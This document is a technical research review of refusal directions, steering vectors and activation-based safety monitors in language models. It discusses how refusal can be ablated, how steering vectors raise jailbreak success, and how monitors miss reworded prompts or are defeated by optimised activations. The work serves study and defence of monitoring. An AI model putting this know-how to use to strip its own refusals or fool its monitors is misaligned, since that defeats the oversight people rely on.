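A shared control should make refusal easy to remove with one well-chosen vector. In Joad and colleagues' main results, a mixed direction removed 70 to 87 per cent of refusals, which seems to support this, but details in their appendix weaken that support. The Gemma and Llama figures come from the best of five random samples of specially filtered prompts, and the Qwen figure comes from a direction built from a single data set rather than all 11 kinds. Plain mixtures of all 11 removed on average 46 per cent of refusals in Gemma, 38 per cent in Llama and 35 per cent in Qwen, where the result ranged from 17 to 64 per cent depending on the prompts used.

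The best mixed direction in Gemma also had uneven coverage, removing 97 per cent of refusals in the seven safety and policy categories but 41 per cent in the other four. We would expect roughly this from a cone with a large common part, since one vector removes that part and leaves components that have no direction in common. We would also expect it if Gemma had two separate mechanisms, one for each group of categories.

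### Whether different vectors use the same circuits

If refusal vectors share a control, they should act through the same parts of the model. Cheng and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they compared three vectors: the difference in means, a vector trained to predict the text of refusals, and one trained to prefer refusals over compliant answers. The vectors' circuits were interchangeable, and any two overlapped by about 90 per cent.

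They also traced how the effect spreads. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights $a_j$ that add up to one. If an experimenter adds $\alpha s$ to every token's activation, and we ignore the model's normalisation step, the head's output becomes

$$\sum_j a_j W(h_j + \alpha s) = \sum_j a_j W h_j + \alpha W s ,$$

where the matrix $W$ determines what the head passes on. The vector's direct contribution, $\alpha W s$, is the same wherever the head is looking. Accordingly, when Cheng and colleagues froze the attention weights at their unsteered values, steering lost only about 9 per cent of its effect on average across three models. Freezing the information that the heads pass on cost it 64 per cent.

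This helps explain how vectors with low cosines can act alike. Two vectors $s$ and $s'$ have the same direct effect on a head whenever $Ws = Ws'$, which can hold for very different vectors because $W$ discards most dimensions of activation space. In one head of Gemma 2 2B, $Ws$ pointed towards words like "forbidden" for all three vectors. Some later heads responded to two of the vectors but not the third. Cheng and colleagues set 85 to 96 per cent of each vector's coordinates to zero, depending on the model, and the vectors kept most of their effect. The coordinates that mattered overlapped between methods more than expected by chance.

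The result is weaker evidence against a cone than it may seem. Each connection in a circuit carries a vector, so two steering vectors could send different signals through the same circuit. All three steering vectors also came from harmful and harmless prompts, at one layer per model, so they may all represent the same kind of refusal. The study has no circuit for an unrelated concept, such as sentiment, so it is unclear whether the circuit is specific to refusal or whether almost any vector added at that layer would act through it. Comparing the circuits for two of the 11 kinds of refusal, such as hate speech and incomplete requests, would be a better test.

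### How many dimensions steering needs

Wang and colleagues define a behaviour's *steering dimensionality* as the smallest number $t$ of dimensions that controls it reliably. Control should improve, or at least not get worse, as the experimenter adds dimensions up to $t$, and then level off. This has to hold both for adding vectors to induce the behaviour and for ablating the subspace to suppress it. A response counts as a success only if it is also coherent.

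They used three methods to build subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from the differences between paired activations. K-means sorts the differences into clusters and takes the average of each, so with one cluster it gives the difference in means. The second method is singular value decomposition, and the third is principal component analysis, which applies the same decomposition after subtracting the average difference.

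Wang and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For safety refusals, the pairs were 200 harmful and harmless prompts. For refusals in general, a language model wrote 200 harmless questions, and the tested model answered each one with and without refusing. A second language model checked the answers, leaving 200 pairs. They tested addition on 50 harmless questions and ablation on 50 examples in each of four settings: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful ones, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with the same instruction.

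One dimension was enough to induce and suppress safety refusals in both models. All three methods found a working direction in Qwen, but principal component analysis failed in Llama. Principal component analysis subtracts the average difference between pairs, which removes the shift that all the pairs share, and that shift probably controls refusal.

Refusals in general were harder to control. In Llama, adding vectors from the general subspaces worked better as the number of dimensions rose to three under K-means, but ablating up to five dimensions did not suppress refusal in any of the four settings. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals, but removing three or five dimensions also made the text less coherent. The safety subspaces did little to stop the models refusing harmless questions when instructed to refuse.

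Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal in general has a richer geometry than safety refusal, but the results for Llama suggest another explanation. In one of the four settings, which used plain harmful requests, five dimensions taken from finished answers did not suppress refusals, although a single direction taken from prompts does. The subspace was therefore missing a direction that Llama is known to have, so the problem may be where the researchers took the activations rather than how many dimensions they used. An activation recorded after a refusal reflects text already written and may not contain whatever led the model to refuse. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by recording activations just before the model answers the same harmless questions with and without the instruction to refuse.

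The tests with added vectors have a more basic limit. Adding $k$ vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ with fixed strengths $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ gives

$$h' = h + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k = h + v, \qquad v = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i v_i ,$$

which is steering with the single vector $v$. Wang and colleagues chose one set of strengths on validation prompts and used it for every test prompt. A larger subspace can contain a better vector, but this kind of steering can never require more than one.

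### When more vectors help, and what they cost

Several vectors can do more than a single vector only if their strengths vary from prompt to prompt, or if the experimenter ablates them. Varying the strengths would help when strengthening refusal, because the response could then suit the request. A model could ask for missing details when a question is incomplete and give a safety reason when it declines a dangerous one. Joad and colleagues' results for Gemma suggest that separate vectors could produce these differences, though the system would first have to classify the request.

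Steering with more vectors can also damage the model's text. Winninger steered Qwen 3 8B towards refusal on harmless prompts, using five directions one at a time. The first direction induced refusal, while the second did so on some prompts but soon turned the output into nonsense. The third and fourth had almost no effect, and the fifth had none. Winninger can't rule out a mistake in the implementation, but on these results the second direction causes much of the disturbance the model can tolerate while inducing little refusal.

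In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) found that steering vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness made models easier to jailbreak. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the average success rate of attacks rose from 9.0 to 26.8 per cent. Removing the standard refusal direction from the steering vectors lowered it to 18.8 per cent. Removing a direction trained to preserve refusal lowered it to 7.5 per cent and kept about 88 per cent of the intended steering effect. The standard direction therefore misses much of what made the vectors harmful, which counts against treating it as the whole of refusal.

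Li and Kasneci also tried removing larger subspaces from a power-seeking vector in Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives changes relative to the unsteered model, with the intended effect on a ten-point scale:

| Directions removed | Attack success, percentage points | Intended effect | Refusals of benign prompts, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.9 | +1.10 | +0.2 |
| 1 | −6.8 | +1.11 | +0.4 |
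| 2 | −8.7 | +0.49 | +1.0 |
| 4 | −6.8 | +0.96 | +0.6 |
| 8 | −6.0 | +0.95 | +0.4 |

One direction gave the best overall trade-off, and Li and Kasneci take this as a reason not to use more. But the comparison can't tell us how many dimensions refusal has. If $P$ projects onto the subspace they remove, then the steering vector $v$ loses the single vector $Pv$, and

$$v - Pv = v - \hat u\hat u^{\top}v, \qquad \hat u = \frac{Pv}{\lVert Pv\rVert}.$$

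Removing one direction, $\hat u$, has exactly the same result. One direction could therefore have achieved everything in the rows for two, four and eight directions, and the rows differ because of how well the training went. Removing several directions from the model's activations is a different operation, because activations vary from prompt to prompt and no single $\hat u$ works for all of them.

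### Why control by one vector does not imply one ray

If refusal activations lay on one ray, we would expect a single vector to induce every kind of refusal. A five-ray cone also gives this result if the model tolerates the extra strength that the cone's central vector needs.

Recorded activations can help distinguish the two accounts. An experimenter could compute the central vector from many kinds of refusal, project it out of the activations, and check whether the remainders differ by kind. If there is one ray, only noise and differences in topic should remain. If there are five equally spaced rays, the average remainders for the five kinds should point away from one another, with cosines near $-0.25$. This test requires the apex to be at zero, because subtracting the average of the five kinds would produce the same cosines even from pure noise. Prompts rewritten to change the reason for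 refusal but keep the topic, like those Joad and colleagues used, would help rule out topic as the cause.

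## What activation monitors cover and what they miss

A linear monitor is a probe with an alarm threshold. Let $x$ be an activation measured from the harmless average, $w$ a probe vector of length one and $t$ the threshold. The alarm condition is

$$w^{\top}x \ge t .$$

The monitor therefore flags every activation in a half-space, and differences perpendicular to $w$ don't affect the score. If activations have 4,096 coordinates, two of them can differ along all 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to $w$ and still get the same score.

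### When one probe covers a whole cone

Suppose the activations for a harmful behaviour fill a cone $C$ with its apex at the harmless average. The dual cone contains every probe vector that never gives a negative score to a member of $C$:

$$C^{*} = \{\,w : w^{\top}x \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } x \in C\,\}.$$

Testing a probe only requires checking its scores on the extreme rays, because a mixture's score is the same mixture of the rays' scores. One probe gives every variant of the behaviour a positive score exactly when it lies in the interior of the dual cone, since a probe on the boundary scores zero on at least one extreme ray.

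In a plane, a wedge of angle $\theta$ has a dual wedge of angle $180^\circ - \theta$. The 45-degree wedge between $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ has a dual 135 degrees wide, so many probes cover it. A 170-degree wedge leaves only a 10-degree range of probe directions. But every pointed polyhedral cone has at least one covering probe, such as the vector $g$ used earlier to rescale activations.

Training doesn't always find a direction that scores well on every ray of a cone. Suppose a behaviour has two perpendicular rays, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A probe trained only on the first ray points along it, so it scores 1 on that ray and 0 on the second. The bisector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ scores 0.707 on both. Mixed training data help only if the mixture is reasonably balanced. If 95 per cent of the harmful examples lie on the first ray, the difference in means is proportional to $(0.95, 0.05)$ and scores only 0.053 on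 the second ray.

In a similar case, Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, compared two kinds of harm in records of AI agents using software tools. Harmful content is visible in the text, while unsafe tool use depends on whether an action fits its context. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind from matched pairs of safe and unsafe records. In a Qwen and a Llama model, the two directions had a cosine near zero in most layers. Directions computed from separate halves of the same pairs had cosines of up to 0.81 and 0.87, so noise doesn't explain the near-zero cosine between the two kinds.

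They also removed the direction that separates all unsafe records from safe ones, then trained a separate detector for each harm. The detectors had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own harm and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. The procedure alone would produce similarly low scores on the other harm. If the removed direction is the difference in means, what remains of the two harms must point in opposite directions, whatever the angle between them was before. The near-zero cosines are better evidence, although the pairs for the two harms came from different benchmarks.

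A single linear probe trained on six benchmarks learned to respond to both unsafe tool use and harmful content, although its training examples were labelled only "safe" or "unsafe". Half of its response to unsafe tool use came from 23 of the 2,560 coordinates, and half of its response to harmful content came from 16. Each group contributed little to the other response (10.9 and 0.7 per cent). Similarly, a truth probe that Ying and colleagues trained on every domain worked where single-domain probes had failed.

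### Three ways to monitor a wide cone

A positive score is useful only if it is large relative to the noise. For $r$ perpendicular rays, the central probe scores $1/\sqrt r$ on each, the same cosine that limited a single steering vector. An experimenter can compensate by lengthening a steering vector, but scaling up a monitor's score scales up its noise by the same factor.

An alternative is to train one probe per ray and raise an alarm if any of them fires, but this produces more false alarms. If each of five probes fires on 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the combined rate is 5 per cent if no two ever fire on the same prompt, 4.9 per cent if they fire independently, and 1 per cent if they always fire together. For independent probes, keeping the combined rate at 1 per cent requires a rate of about 0.2 per cent for each probe, which raises each probe's threshold from 2.33 to 2.88 standard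 deviations.

A monitor can also find the point in the cone nearest to the activation and measure how far that point is from the apex. Wei, Wainwright and Guntuboyina (2017), in *The geometry of hypothesis testing over convex cones*, show that this is what the likelihood-ratio test does under Gaussian noise. The test compares how well the best-fitting point in the cone explains the data with how well the apex does, and the comparison reduces to the squared length of the projection:

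$$T(x) = \lVert \Pi_C(x)\rVert^2 .$$

For perpendicular rays, $T$ is the sum of the squares of the positive components along the rays. Under standard Gaussian noise, each component has an average square of 1 and is negative half the time, so it adds 0.5 to $T$ on average. Noise alone therefore gives an expected $T$ of 0.5 for a single ray and 2.5 for a cone with five perpendicular rays. The expected $T$ is 5 for the five-dimensional subspace, which also counts negative components.

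The table compares these designs when a harmful prompt shifts the activation by four standard deviations and the total false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. The figures come from the noise model, not from experiments.

| Monitor for five perpendicular rays | Detected, shift along one ray | Detected, shift along the centre |
|---|---|---|
| One central probe | 30% | 95% |
| Alarm if any of five probes fires | 87% | 52% |
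| Length of projection onto the cone | 82% | 88% |
| Length of projection onto the subspace | 74% | 74% |

The central probe misses most pure variants, while separate probes miss about half of the even mixtures. The projection always detects nearly as many shifts as the best design, but it requires knowing the cone, and its advantage shrinks as the cone narrows. The central probe detects 78 per cent of shifts along a single ray when the five rays have pairwise cosines of 0.5, and 93 per cent when the cosines are 0.9.

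Wei and colleagues' results show how detection scales with dimension. With $d$ perpendicular rays, the squared shift that the projection test needs for reliable detection grows like $\sqrt d$. The same is true of a subspace, so knowing the signs improves detection only by a constant factor. A test based on the central direction needs a squared shift that grows like $d$. For a round cone of fixed angle, the required shift stays constant in any number of dimensions, because every member has a substantial component along the axis. The projection test isn't always the best. If the cone combines a round cone with one extra direction of unknown sign, a test that uses only two coordinates needs a far smaller shift in high dimensions.

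These calculations assume equal noise in every direction. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so an experimenter would have to rescale them first and then use the angles measured after rescaling.

Shah and colleagues used the any-probe design to test their 55 harm probes on new data, taking the highest score for each prompt. The probes were nearly parallel, so taking the highest score is close to using one probe with a lower threshold. It adds little coverage and few false alarms, whereas 55 independent probes, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, would together flag 42 per cent of harmless prompts. In Qwen2 7B, the combined monitor classified many harmful prompts as safe. The harmless prompts in this test were school mathematics problems, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests.

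### A polytope of safe states

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, trained many boundaries together instead of one probe per category. Their Safety Polytope first converts an activation $h$ into 16,384 non-negative features $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + e)$, where $E$ and $e$ are learned. It then classifies the activation as safe if

$$\phi_k^{\top} f \le \xi_k \quad\text{for every } k = 1, \dots, K .$$

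An activation counts as unsafe if it violates any of the inequalities. Each inequality defines a boundary, or *facet*, that is flat in feature space but can curve in activation space, so even a polytope with one facet is not a linear probe.

On BeaverTails, a set of question-and-answer pairs in 14 harm categories, the extra facets improved accuracy only slightly when Chen and colleagues pooled the categories. An ordinary neural network of similar size did better still:

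| Model | One facet | Safety Polytope | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 80.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 79.5% | 80.3% | 83.1% |

Some individual categories show much larger gains. In Llama 2, accuracy rose from 55 to 75.5 per cent on misinformation but did not improve on drug abuse or financial crime. Unreliable training probably accounts for part of these gains. In Ministral, the one-facet detector for animal abuse scored exactly 50 per cent in every run, which suggests it learned nothing. On political topics, the same model scored 86.9 per cent with one facet and 57 per cent with thirty, even though thirty facets can always reproduce the boundary that one facet draws.

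The facets specialised to some extent, even though the training data had no category labels. Chen and colleagues hid words in texts about child abuse and measured how each facet's output changed. One facet responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. Without the feature encoder, single facets responded to many categories. Training also reassigns some unsafe examples at random to spread them across facets, which partly explains why the model uses several, though many still stayed inactive.

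*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also compared one boundary with several. It trained models to be less harmful, using either single probes or sets of 16 at the same layer as the training signal. Both produced similar trade-offs between harmfulness and general ability.

### How the polytope relates to a cone

If the safe states form a polytope, the unsafe region is everything outside it. That region is a union of half-spaces and usually isn't convex, so the unsafe states need not form a convex cone.

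When every threshold $\xi_k$ is zero, the safe region is the set of points that have no positive inner product with any facet vector $\phi_k$. This region is the *polar cone* of $N$, the conic hull of the facet vectors, and the polar cone is the negative of the dual cone. For the facet vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, $N$ is the upper-right quarter of the plane and the safe region is the lower-left quarter. The monitor flags the other three quarters, including points such as $(1,-5)$ that lie far outside $N$.

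Wei and colleagues use Moreau's theorem, which splits any vector into two perpendicular parts, its projections onto a cone and onto the polar cone. The length of an activation's projection onto $N$ is therefore its distance from the safe region. With zero thresholds, an alarm from any facet means only that this distance is positive. Noise around the apex would trigger that alarm constantly, for example in 31 out of 32 cases with five perpendicular facets, so a practical monitor needs thresholds above zero.

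If harmful activations form a pointed cone with a harmless apex, one half-space is enough to give them all positive scores, and more facets help only against noise. Several facets are needed when harmful activations lie on opposite sides of the harmless ones. The number of facets that works best therefore does not show how many rays the cone has.

### Two planes for each category

Uehara, Imai and colleagues (July 2026) reported in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* that two planes per harm category are usually enough. They replaced the feature encoder with a sparse autoencoder and trained a separate detector for each BeaverTails category. In Qwen3.5 9B, two planes worked best for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies of about 95 to 99 per cent.

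That result can't show that one plane is too few. Uehara and colleagues sorted the unsafe examples into clusters and used as many planes as the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score, a measure of how well separated the clusters are. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so the method can't return one. Their separate search with randomly placed planes also started at two. Because two was the smallest possible result, it is compatible with a single half-space for most categories.

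It also applies to one category at a time. The detector for all 14 categories together used 36 boundaries. Running separate detectors instead would bring back the problem of false alarms. The best training schedule for two-boundary detectors gave a false-alarm rate of 3.3 per cent, and 14 independent detectors at that rate would flag about 37 per cent of harmless examples.

Uehara and colleagues also tried round cones as the unsafe region. Each cone has an axis and a learned angle, and becomes a half-space at 90 degrees. Most categories ended up with angles between 70 and 90 degrees, although a few, such as self-harm, were closer to 50. In 16,384 dimensions, the wider cones differ greatly from half-spaces, although Uehara and colleagues describe them as close. A random direction is typically within half a degree of perpendicular to the axis, so an 80-degree cone excludes nearly all random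 directions, whereas a half-space contains half of them. The features are non-negative and therefore not random, but the angle alone is a poor measure of how much a cone excludes.

In the detector for all categories, cones were 95.6 per cent accurate and flat boundaries 94.0 per cent. Uehara and colleagues attribute the gap to the flat boundaries' unequal scaling, which the cones corrected, so the gap isn't clear evidence that unsafe activations are cone-shaped. In a more practical test with 482 prompts on Qwen2 1.5B, adding the flat-boundary monitor raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4 to 84.1 per cent, but lowered the share of helpful requests allowed from 96.5 to 89.3 per cent.

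### From known harms to new ones

Detectors can transfer well between categories within one data set. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) trained detectors on all but one harm category and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each category. The detectors separated harmful from benign text almost perfectly across the 14 BeaverTails categories. On XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that look similar, they did noticeably worse on one category. If each category had its own perpendicular ray, a detector trained on 13 of them would do no better than chance on the fourteenth, so the categories must overlap substantially in how the model represents them.

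Transfer is weaker when the whole data set changes. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a classifier of malicious prompts based on Llama 3.1 8B activations. Its AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test prompts came from a data set left out of training. Jiao and Anderson's linear probe dropped further. Its average macro-F1, which gives safe and unsafe records equal weight, fell from 80.7 when training included all six benchmarks to 62.6 when it left out the one being tested. Missing rays alone can't explain these drops, because a new data set also brings new wording, formats and harmless examples.

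Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, isolated the effect of wording. They tested 38 activation monitors on 15 models, using existing requests that they or others had reworded to make harmful ones look harmless and harmless ones look alarming. They set each monitor's threshold to flag as many benign prompts as the model itself refused, about one in twenty. The monitors were nearly perfect on familiar prompts. On reworded ones, a linear probe at the end of the instruction caught 31.5 per cent of harmful prompts, while the model itself refused 32.1 per cent and a classifier given only a numerical summary of the text caught 32.7 per cent.

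A monitor placed just before the model's reply did better, catching 43.9 per cent, but its scores largely followed the model's own decision to refuse. It therefore can't flag a harmful request that the model is fully willing to answer, which is when a monitor is most needed. Part of the improvement also came from replies in which the model had hedged or refused, but in words that Mishra and colleagues' word-matching rule counted as an answer.

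Monitors can also fail because of where their threshold is set. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests kept working after further training had turned the model's safety direction by up to 35 degrees. The cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, so the original probe would still pick up most of the signal. But a threshold set on one data set did not work on another, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign prompts that sounded harmful. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) used pairs of harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic. A harmful request could score above its partner but below the legitimate requests in other pairs, so lowering a common threshold to catch more harm also blocked more legitimate work. Adding rays to a monitor doesn't help when harmful and harmless activations overlap.

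For honesty, choosing a suitable subspace may help more than adding probes. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) built a low-dimensional space from prompts that gave the model contrasting personas. Probes for deception and sycophancy trained in that space generalised better across ten data sets than probes trained on raw activations. Projecting activations into such a space discards incidental features of the training data, but the monitor then misses any variant that lies outside the subspace.

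### What lies outside the half-space

A linear monitor misses every activation on the far side of its boundary. Suppose we add a third dimension to the two-ray example, and a new variant of the behaviour produces activations along $(0,0,1)$. The bisector and both separate probes score it zero, and its projection onto the known cone also has length zero. A more elaborate monitor can cover the known cone better, but it still misses new directions like this one.

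A monitor can also miss short activations inside the cone. The dual cone guarantees them a positive score, but an alarm requires a score of at least $t$, and every cone contains points arbitrarily close to its apex, which score below $t$. Wei and colleagues exclude a ball around the apex from their analysis because no test can reliably tell points inside it from noise.

The same method can protect some models much better than others. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of polytope in three models to move unsafe activations back into the safe region while the model wrote its answer, and tested it against an attack they had left out of training. The attack's success rate fell from 60 to 2 per cent in Llama 2 and from 100 to 14 per cent in Ministral, but stayed at 100 per cent in Qwen2 1.5B.

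Optimising against an activation monitor can defeat it, and *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports that targeted changes to activations reversed a monitor's rankings in all ten settings it tested. Knowing the cone exactly would not prevent this, because the cone summarises the activations that a particular set of prompts produced at one layer, and the dual cone's guarantee covers only activations inside the original cone. A guarantee about behaviour would require proof that the model can't behave harmfully from any activation outside the cone. Recovering the cone's rays from data doesn't prove this, and neither does a perfect detection score on known prompts.
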